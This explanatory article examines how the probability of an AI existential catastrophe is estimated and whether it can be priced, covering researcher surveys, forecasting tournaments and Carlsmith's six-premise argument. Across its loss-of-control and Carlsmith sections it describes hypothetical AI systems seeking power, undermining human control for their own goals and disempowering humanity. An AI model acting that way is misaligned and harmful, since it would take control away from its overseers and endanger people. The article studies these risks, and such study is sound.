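# Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be given a price? How the risk is estimated and why the numbers are disputed

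## What a catastrophe probability is, and three ways it could become a price

A catastrophe probability is an estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe within a given period. An existential catastrophe means human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. People in the field call this probability "p(doom)", and their estimates range from almost zero to almost one. Economists, forecasters and AI companies have tried to weigh such estimates against the value of more capable AI, which raises the question of whether a catastrophe probability can serve as a price.

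Much of the public first heard these numbers in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, after three years training models there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", Hindustan Times reported in *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributed the online panic that followed to millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely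 discuss such odds.

That same week Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training technique that made ChatGPT possible, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and issued his own warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the industry was on track to reduce that risk to "an acceptable level". The statement, as quoted in Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, includes no percentage. Christiano may have given figures elsewhere. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), citing the website Gizmodo, reports that he put the probability of catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and called both figures personal judgments. Both are second-hand, so they deserve some caution.

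### What kind of number it is

Some probabilities are frequencies, calculated by counting cases. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt found from parish death records that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of p(doom), begins with Graunt because anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation.

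Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. Hubinger's 10% is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said he had no quantitative model and no reference class, meaning a set of past cases whose frequency could stand in for the chance of the new one. Any number, he said, expresses "someone's subjective opinion". Wiblin (2026) published the lecture in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who introduced Christiano, holds the same view of his own figure. Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that Hinton puts the risk at 10% to 20% and told CNN that people who estimate such things are making "a wild guess".

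The lack of precedent is only part of why the probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate. No asteroid has ever destroyed a human civilisation, yet astronomers can give a credible probability that one will, because they agree on how an impact comes about and each new observation narrows the same few unknowns. *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts the asteroid case for this reason. In a reply to a reader, its author argues that AI is different because people disagree about what causes what, so the same evidence won't necessarily bring their estimates closer. This seems right, and it helps explain why the estimates vary so widely. Scribner reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a founder of AMI Labs, calls doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Reading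 more of the same incident reports is unlikely to close a gap of that size.

Credences without a track record can still be tested for coherence, meaning agreement with the rules of probability. Someone who gives 20% to loss of control by 2036 and 30% to loss of control by 2036 followed by extinction has broken the rules, since the second event cannot happen without the first. Someone who gives 4% to an event within one year must give at least 4% to the same event within three. Christiano's reported pair of probabilities is coherent. But coherence is a weak test, because Yampolskiy's and LeCun's estimates could each be coherent even though they cannot both be close to the truth.

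### Event, period and condition

The probability of an AI catastrophe is nicknamed "p(doom)", but nobody has fixed what "doom" covers. Some people mean extinction, Scribner notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined the term in a LessWrong comment in 2009, and it remained half-joking shorthand among AI researchers and the forum's readers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and other well-known scientists began to warn of the risks.

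Loss of control has a fairly settled definition. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, uses the term for scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". In its account, people may passively hand over control, or AI systems may undermine it in pursuit of their own goals. Below, the term refers to irreversible loss of control.

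An AI takeover and human extinction could each happen without the other. Christiano, in his lecture, thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, and he held that it would end human self-determination even if nobody died. Extinction could happen without a takeover if people used an obedient AI to build a weapon that kills everyone. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans. His colleague Samuel Marks, whom International Business Times also quotes, spoke of "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which is a wider event and so should get a higher number. Some terrible events fall outside all of these definitions. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* cites a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few warheads. Such a war could still kill billions,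 and a low p(doom) doesn't rule out a high chance of that.

The period matters as much as the event, and here some arithmetic is useful. Suppose the chance of catastrophe over a whole period is P, and the period divides into n equally risky steps. Humanity gets through the period only by getting through every step, so the chances of survival multiply, and the risk p of a single step is

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

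If P is 10% over ten years, p is about 1.05% a year. If the industry makes 20 equally risky model releases in that decade, each carries a risk of about 0.53%. Even a 1% risk per release would give about an 18% chance of catastrophe over 20 releases.

Newspapers slip on this. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives Hubinger's period as "this decade" in the summary at the top and as "within the next decade" in the text. One of those periods has about four years left to run and the other has ten. Squeezing 10% into the shorter one more than doubles the risk per year. (The sign in front of the number also tends to get lost. "More than 10%" is a floor, and a person who believes 40% could honestly sign it.)

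A constant rate is a convenient assumption, but most of the people who state these numbers do not believe it. Christiano reportedly gave 4% for one year and 15% for three. A steady 4% a year would give only 11.5% over three years, so the second and third years must average nearly 6% each. This fits his lecture, in which he said that much of the risk lies further in the future. Hubinger expects the risk to rise even more steeply. In a follow-up post he called the risk from present models low and said he worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arising from AI systems that improve their own successors.

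So a safety team judging one model and a researcher judging the industry's next decade are answering different questions, and their answers can be far apart without either being wrong. If 17 releases each carried a 0.1% risk and the next three each carried 2.9%, the total would again be 10%. For most of the decade, the safety team could correctly report a very small risk per model while the researcher correctly put the risk for the whole decade at 10%. On this reading, Anthropic's August 2026 assessment, which called the risk from its models low, is consistent with Hubinger's post, though some coverage presented them as if one undercut the other.

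A catastrophe probability also depends on a condition, which is the part of the claim that people drop first. Malcolm Sharpe, a reader commenting on the newsletter AI Snake Oil, pointed out that p(doom) leaves it unclear whether the estimate already counts the human response. An asteroid forecast can ignore that response, though including it would lower the probability because people who saw the asteroid coming would try to stop it. The probability of an AI catastrophe depends mostly on human choices. Christiano's "coin flip", the most widely repeated figure from his lecture, applies only if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes the probability is much lower because he does not expect them to do that.

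The figures linked to Paul Christiano are a good example because they come from one careful person, yet seem to contradict each other when listed without context. The oldest are from an April 2023 blog post. One of the newest is from a summary by his interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which the blogger thezvi (2026) relays in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

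| Date | Event | Period | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future | Ten years after powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI | About 50% |
| April 2023 | AI takeover | Not stated | Someone builds powerful AI | About 20% |
| September 2026 (second-hand) | Catastrophic loss of control | One year | Not stated | 4% |
| September 2026 (second-hand) | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | Not stated | 15% |
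| November 2026 | AI takeover | Not stated with the figure | Fastest and easiest development | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November 2026 (Patel's summary) | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government exists | One year | No slowing down | 1 in 3 |

The last row gives the probability that a system capable of causing a catastrophe exists, not the probability of a catastrophe itself, so the average of the right-hand column would be meaningless.

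### Three senses of "price"

Suppose the event, the period and the condition are all clear. A company has a new model ready. Its safety team says releasing it carries a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe, and its product team says releasing it will earn $20 billion. Someone asks what the 1% costs. This question could mean at least three things.

It could mean a betting price, the sum at which someone would buy or sell a ticket that pays a fixed amount if the event occurs. For a ticket that pays $100 on catastrophe, a person with a credence of 1% should be willing to buy at anything under $1 and to sell at anything over it. If the product team privately thinks the chance is one in a thousand, it should sell the same ticket for anything above ten cents, and the two teams have room for a trade. A price of this kind measures belief. The $20 billion has no part in it, and neither does the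 badness of the catastrophe. (Who would be around to collect is a fair question.)

The price could also be a willingness to pay, the most that a person or a society would give up to remove the risk. This price depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. US policy uses a value of a statistical life of about $10 million, which is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Paying $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, for example, implies that value. At the same rate, each person would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death. For the roughly 340 million people in the United States, the total is $34 trillion, and the product team's $20 billion would cover the risk only if the chance of catastrophe were below about six in a million. The calculation is crude because it applies a value for small risks to a large one and leaves out people abroad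 and future generations. It does show that the $20 billion should be compared with what people would pay to remove the risk, and that most of the people who bear the risk are not the ones who earn the money.

The remaining sense is a risk budget, a fixed allowance of risk that a developer may use up, negotiate over or trade. Suppose the company has allowed itself a 10% risk over the decade, spread over 20 releases. At 1%, the new model would use up the allowance for nearly two of them. The product team can offer to cancel a later release, ask another developer for some of its unused allowance if the rules permit trading, or press the safety team to revise its estimate to 0.5%. The last option is much the easiest, which is a reason to worry about risk budgets. Money helps decide which release gets the allowance, but the size of the allowance has to be set some other way.

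A budget also differs from the risk thresholds that Song and colleagues describe, where action such as added safeguards is required once a system crosses a set level. A company below a threshold has met its requirement, while one below its budget has an allowance of risk it can still use. Christiano's phrase "an acceptable level" could fit either arrangement, and he did not say who would decide what is acceptable.

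None of the September statements contained a price in any of these senses. Hubinger's ">10%" was his estimate of the chance of extinction, not an offer to accept that risk in exchange for something.

There are two objections to turning these probabilities into a price. The first is that people's credences about AI catastrophe, and the bets and trade-offs that should follow from them, are inconsistent under the rules of probability, so they do not yield a single price. The second is that the estimates cannot be verified, because nobody would be left to check them if the world did not survive, and survival would refute neither an estimate of 1% nor one of 50%.

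## What surveys and forecasting tournaments have found

Researchers have asked thousands of people the same question about AI catastrophe, and the answers can be used to partly test both objections. Asking people for their credences and combining the answers is called elicitation. Surveys collect quick answers from many people, while in tournaments fewer people spend weeks making, debating and revising their forecasts, and are paid for accuracy where possible.

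### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In autumn 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Of these, 15% took part, or 2,778 people (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

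AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three wordings of the question about catastrophe. All three concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the period.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" causing the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
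| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances" causing it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The survey assigned question wordings to respondents at random, so only a quarter of them answered the 100-year question. Critics who noticed this wrongly concluded that the others had skipped it. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that 95% or more of the people who answered anything answered some version of each extinction question.

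AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, while Hubinger's and Christiano's warnings were in the news. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account from Portfolio, gives the figures on extinction. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. On the general wording, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Because the answers were collected 21 months before publication, they cannot reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

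Researchers who take the risk seriously don't necessarily want AI progress to slow down. In the same survey, 34% of respondents said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% said slower progress would, and 29% chose the current pace.

### A part that is likelier than the whole

The second row of the table should not be higher than the first. A catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of AI catastrophe, so anyone who gives it a 10% chance must give AI catastrophe of any kind at least a 10% chance. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, the researchers' median estimate was 10% for a catastrophe caused by inability to control AI and 5% for an AI catastrophe of any kind.

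Chance is a poor explanation for the gap of 3.2 percentage points between the two means. With the sample sizes and spreads that Grace and colleagues report for 2023, the gap is about 2.7 times its standard error. If the wording made no difference, random allocation would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

Each person saw only one of the three wordings, so this result doesn't mean that anyone's views were inconsistent. Each of the 661 people who answered the question about control might have given an equal or higher number for the general one. But the groups should have held roughly the same views, so the wording must have affected the answers.

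Naming a mechanism in the question could have raised respondents' estimates in at least two ways, both consistent with the data. A mechanism makes an event easier to picture, and psychologists have long known that people often rate a detailed story as more probable than the bare event it contains. Or some respondents may have read the question as asking how likely extinction is if humans turn out to be unable to control advanced AI. That probability can easily exceed the overall chance of an AI catastrophe, so respondents who gave a higher number for this reason made no mistake.

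The median estimate among AI researchers depends on how the question is worded, and in 2023 the wording could double it. If one person held both medians at once, a bookmaker could offer them a set of bets that guaranteed a loss. That argument doesn't apply directly to a group of people, but an official who wants to use the group's estimate to set a price still has to choose a wording.

Another mismatch in the same survey is harder to explain by differences in who answered each question. Nearly every respondent also answered a question about the effects on humanity if machines one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans. They divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The mean for the worst category was 9%, while the mean across the three extinction questions, answered by largely the same people, was about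 16.6%.

Extinction is surely an extremely bad outcome, and assuming a more powerful technology should not make it less likely. So some respondents must have given inconsistent answers, unless they consider weaker AI more dangerous than stronger AI or think permanent disempowerment could turn out tolerably well. Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians, all of which were 5% or 10%. One plausible cause of the inconsistency is the question format, though this is speculative. People may leave more room for other outcomes when they have to divide 100% among them than when they are asked only for the probability of one terrible outcome.

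Answers about timing show the same sensitivity. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but it did not reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains this 69-year gap, which was still 56 years in the 2024 survey.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea that AI threatens it. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents first answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality. This answers a charge of one-sidedness, but randomly assigning the wording cannot measure the effect of raising the subject. An open question comes closer,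 and Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance when asked and still worry mainly about other things.

### Tournaments, and how to score a forecast of extinction

Survey respondents gain nothing by thinking hard. Forecasting tournaments try to fix this with a scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster states a probability f, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The organiser charges a penalty of (f − x)². A forecaster whose real credence is p expects to pay

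p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

which is smallest when f = p, so honesty is the best policy.

The scoring rule doesn't reward honest forecasts of extinction. If extinction happens, nobody is left to collect a prize or receive a penalty, so forecasters can only be penalised if it doesn't happen. That penalty is f², where f is the probability they gave, and they can minimise it by answering zero, whatever they believe.

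The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies forecasting methods, used a workaround called reciprocal scoring in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of other participants, and the institute rewarded them for how accurately they predicted the others' forecasts. The median forecast of a group takes the place of x in the formula. If a forecaster believes that the others are careful and have seen the same evidence, the best guess at their answer is usually the forecaster's own best estimate. But because the method rewards knowledge of what people believe, a group that shared a mistake would score very well.

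The tournament's 169 participants were 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other existential risks and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions. From June to October they forecast in four stages, first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The median AI expert put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. These figures cover only extinction, so they should be lower than those from AI Impacts, which also counted disempowerment.

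The two groups' failure to converge is the most informative result. Sharing evidence should have brought them together if they had differed only because each knew things the other didn't. The result therefore supports the LessWrong essay's point about people who disagree on what causes what.

In 2025, when many of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved, the institute checked which group had been more accurate. Both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%; an AI did so that July. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people with better near-term records did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of the long-run risk.

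This is evidence against the superforecasters' 0.4%, since people who were surprised by the speed of AI may have underrated its dangers too. But the evidence is limited, because the check tested only their forecasts of what AI would be able to do, not their forecasts of whether those abilities would lead to catastrophe. A forecaster can be wrong about mathematics contests and still be right that an AI able to win them won't kill everybody.

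For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute had 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it spend weeks examining each other's reasons. At the end, the median sceptic still put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at roughly 0.1%, and the median worried participant put it at about 20%. Much of the gap was about how soon a catastrophe might happen. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider class of very bad outcomes from AI, the sceptics gave about 30% and the worried group about 40%. A price for the risk therefore depends on how much of it falls within the period the price covers.

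Since 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of specialists, mostly about developments that can be checked within a few years or decades. The panellists also disagree about capabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that one quarter of the panel gave an 81% chance that AI will solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. According to Portfolio, the median panellist expects considerably less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, and the public expects less than the panel on 71% of the questions. Forecasts like these will build the track record that extinction forecasts lack, but only for the early steps of the argument.

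The Delphi method also gets experts to reconsider, by having them answer in several rounds and showing them a summary of the group's answers in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi study of 272 experts. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, they gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm over the next five years if business continues as usual. These estimates can't be compared directly with the tournament's forecasts or with p(doom), because they cover much smaller disasters. The study's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, and $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year.

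### Percentages and odds

Most people have little practice with small probabilities, and a box marked "%" can lead them to type a whole number. Karger and colleagues tested the effect of the answer format by asking college graduates for the probability of extinction from AI. The median was about 2% among those who answered in percentages, and about 1 in 30 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some rare events for comparison. Grace and colleagues cite the result as an extreme example of framing effects and describe the answers as "nearly six orders of magnitude apart".

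This difference makes it hard to set a price. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, as in the US, avoiding a 2% risk of death is worth $200,000 per person, while avoiding a 1 in 30 million risk is worth 33 cents.

The smaller number isn't necessarily the true one. The second group got examples as well as a new format, and a list of freak accidents may lower answers just as a percentage box raises them. AI researchers are also used to working with numbers. Grace and colleagues add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, so it seems unlikely that more examples of rare events would lower their answers to one in millions. Still, the format seems to largely determine the answers of people without settled views.

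### The same question put to language models

In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk put AI Impacts' general question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median of 10.0%. The middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of human researchers. Kauk ran each query five times. At their default settings, the models named loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

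On the face of it, 241 forecasters have reached a consensus that humans could not. But agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that the forecasters could have made different mistakes. Suppose that n estimates are equally reliable and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then worth as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. For 241 models with a correlation of 0.5, this comes to two. Even a correlation of 0.1 would leave fewer than ten.

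Nobody has measured the correlation for this question, but it is probably high, because developers train their models on much the same text, including the published surveys, and then adjust the models' behaviour in similar ways. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and he concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Someone who treats the models' 10% as further evidence for the researchers' 10% may be counting the same opinions twice.

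It is less clear why the models gave 10% when the 2023 median for this wording was 5%. Half of them were released before March 2026, months before AI Impacts published its newer median of 10%, so their figure can't have come from that report. It may have come from the loss-of-control wording, from famous people's statements, or from a general habit of using 10% for small but serious dangers.

Two of Kauk's results don't look like simple copying. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, and longer reasoning raised the upper end of the models' stated ranges without changing the central estimate. If price tracks ability, more capable models may account for something that weaker ones miss, or they may just reproduce a different part of the literature. Kauk suggests testing this by withholding the published estimates from training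 and checking whether the models still give similar estimates.

### Who answers, what they round to, and how to average

Survey estimates can be high because the respondents were already worried about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted AI Impacts' general question. The audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. The wording and answer format differed slightly from the original, and people who choose to attend an event on existential risk are not a random sample.

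Interviews can also have unrepresentative samples. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, released filmed conversations with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who put the chance of extinction at roughly 50%. Palisade admits that it recruited through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the results. The highest answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at a single university. Others thought the risk was low, and a third group said that too little is known to estimate it.

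AI Impacts has done much more to avoid this kind of bias, though 85% of the people it invited in 2023 did not take part. Grace's best evidence that worried researchers did not drive the result is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if every researcher who did not take part would have answered zero, the mean for everyone invited would be about 2.4%, which is the lowest it could be.

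The check on the unconcerned respondents shows that people barely familiar with the subject give the same number as the rest, which is reassuring about bias but much less so about expertise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey, found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. The people who know the newest systems best are also probably underrepresented, because frontier AI companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

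Rounding also makes the survey answers hard to interpret. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the December 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, and he takes the spread to mean that the field cannot agree on anything. All three are numbers that people choose when they have not calculated an answer. Although Hinton has talked of wild guesses, he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A rough guess of 10% could probably stand for anything from 3% to 30%.

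Rounding also explains why the survey's median could double in a year while the mean hardly moved. If most people answer either 5% or 10%, the median stays at 5% until half of respondents say 10% or more, then jumps to 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording, and only the loss-of-control wording exceeded half. In 2024, a modest shift in opinion brought the share for all three wordings together to 51%, enough to move the median to 10%.

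The mean also has a weakness, because a few very high answers dominate it. If five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%, their median is 5% and their mean is about 21%, most of which comes from the 80% answer. If the lowest answer changes from 0.1% to one in ten million, neither figure moves noticeably. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which every answer affects in proportion to how extreme it is. In this example, the same change lowers it from about 5% to 0.9%. It is therefore the most sensitive of the three to the effect of answer format on small probabilities.

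Whether to use the median or the mean depends on the purpose. The median gives the middle researcher's estimate. A government deciding how much to pay to remove the risk should use the mean if it considers each respondent equally likely to be right, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. Pricing the 1,321 answers to AI Impacts' general question in 2023 as a risk of death, at the value of a statistical life, gives $500,000 a person for the median and $1.62 million for the mean.

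## Calculating the probability step by step, and whether the result can be checked

A researcher who answers "10%" in a survey doesn't have to explain where the number came from. Forecasters can show more of their reasoning by splitting a catastrophe into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

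### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He worries that such a system would seek power even if nobody wanted it to, because power helps with almost any goal.

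| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Total if this figure is 10 points lower | Total if it is 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
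| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (capped at 100%) |
| All six figures moved together | 5.1% | 1.6% | 12.7% |

Each figure assumes that every premise above it is true. The 40% for disempowerment, for example, applies to a world in which misaligned AI has already done about as much damage as six Hurricane Katrinas. Because the figures are conditional in this way, the multiplication is valid even when the steps depend on one another:

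0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith regards the result as a lower bound, since AI could seize power even if one or more of the six premises were false. For instance, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

He is least certain of the two 40% figures. On the difficulty of building safe systems, he notes that machine learning selects systems for their behavior without giving developers direct control over their goals. But he thinks training hard against visible power-seeking could help a lot, and ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release. On disempowerment, he expects people to respond to a trillion-dollar disaster, but he is far from sure they would respond well enough.

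Changing any single premise by ten points moves the total by at most 1.3 points. But the errors could all run in the same direction, and changing all six premises by ten points together gives a total anywhere from 1.6% to 12.7%, nearly an eightfold range. Few people could claim to know any of these probabilities to within ten points. When Carlsmith tried low and high guesses, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

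In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the six figures in the text unchanged. Adding ten percentage points to each premise would be enough to produce that rise, so he may not have changed his mind much about any of them. Anyone who now considers APS systems certain to arrive by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100%, which gives an overall estimate of 7.9%.

Twelve reviewers of the report gave overall probabilities ranging from 0.00002% (one in five million) to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's figures and got 3%, which he then revised to about 4%.

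The estimates for each step are more informative than the totals because they reveal disagreements that a survey of totals would miss. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer both arrived at a total of 2%. Wallace gave APS systems a 10% chance of becoming feasible by 2070 and a 95% chance of doing serious damage if the earlier premises held. The anonymous reviewer gave 90% and 10% for the same two steps.

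The steps also help explain extreme answers. David Thorstad, the philosopher at the bottom of the range, gave 0.1% to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build and 0.5% to disempowerment. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both, his total would be 0.7%. Most of the gap between their totals therefore comes from two premises, which they could at least argue about.

### Whether long chains push the answer down

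Another reviewer, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, gave figures that multiply to 44% but put the overall probability at 65%. He and Nate Soares, the reviewer with the highest estimate, worried about what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

Critics say that multiplying the probabilities of many steps produces a low answer whatever the subject. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never gives any step more than 90% cannot give more than 53% to a catastrophe with six steps, or 35% to one with ten, even if every step is bound to happen. People also find it hard to imagine that all the earlier premises have come true. If they judge the chance of disempowerment while still picturing today's AI and today's world, they will probably underestimate it.

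Carlsmith accepts both dangers, but replies that a shorter argument can hide steps that must happen, so cutting the number of premises may replace one bias with another. He rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote it in terms of things going well. Neither check is strong, because he was used to the original six premises and tried to keep his answers consistent.

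Soares thought estimates should treat survival, rather than catastrophe, as the outcome that requires many things to go right. Suppose humanity survives only by passing five tests, each with an 80% chance of success. The probability of survival is then 33%, and that of catastrophe is 67%. A long chain lowers the probability of whichever outcome is at its end, so the choice of chain can strongly influence the estimate before anyone has picked a number. Carlsmith's positive version doesn't test this effect, because it keeps his six steps and reverses their wording.

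*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates's entry in an essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, gives some evidence on the size of the effect. Bates put a modified version of the six steps to 42 people interested in AI risk. Multiplying their average answers for each step gave 18.7%, but their average answer was 23.2% when Bates asked for the overall probability directly. Among the 14 who called themselves experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

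Calculating the probability step by step lowered the estimate by a fifth to a quarter, which is far too little to explain why Carlsmith got 5% and Soares more than 77%. The effect may be larger in other settings, since people who answer both kinds of question in one survey have a reason to make their answers match.

### Bates's 1.6%, and two ways to average

Bates's 18.7% can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5%, because it covers catastrophe from out-of-control AI at any date and assumes that someone has already built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area. Bates did not accept 18.7% as the answer, and the essay became known for a different figure, 1.6%.

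The argument for the lower number starts from the fact that when the steps are multiplied together, one low probability makes the result low, however high the others are. Four steps at 60% followed by one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a step at 100% leaves the total unchanged. Averaging the answers for each step before multiplying hides this effect, because the low answers are averaged with higher ones.

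Bates therefore borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why nobody has detected alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random, then it multiplies the six answers together. It repeats this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Their geometric mean, which for n numbers is the nth root of their product, was 1.6%.

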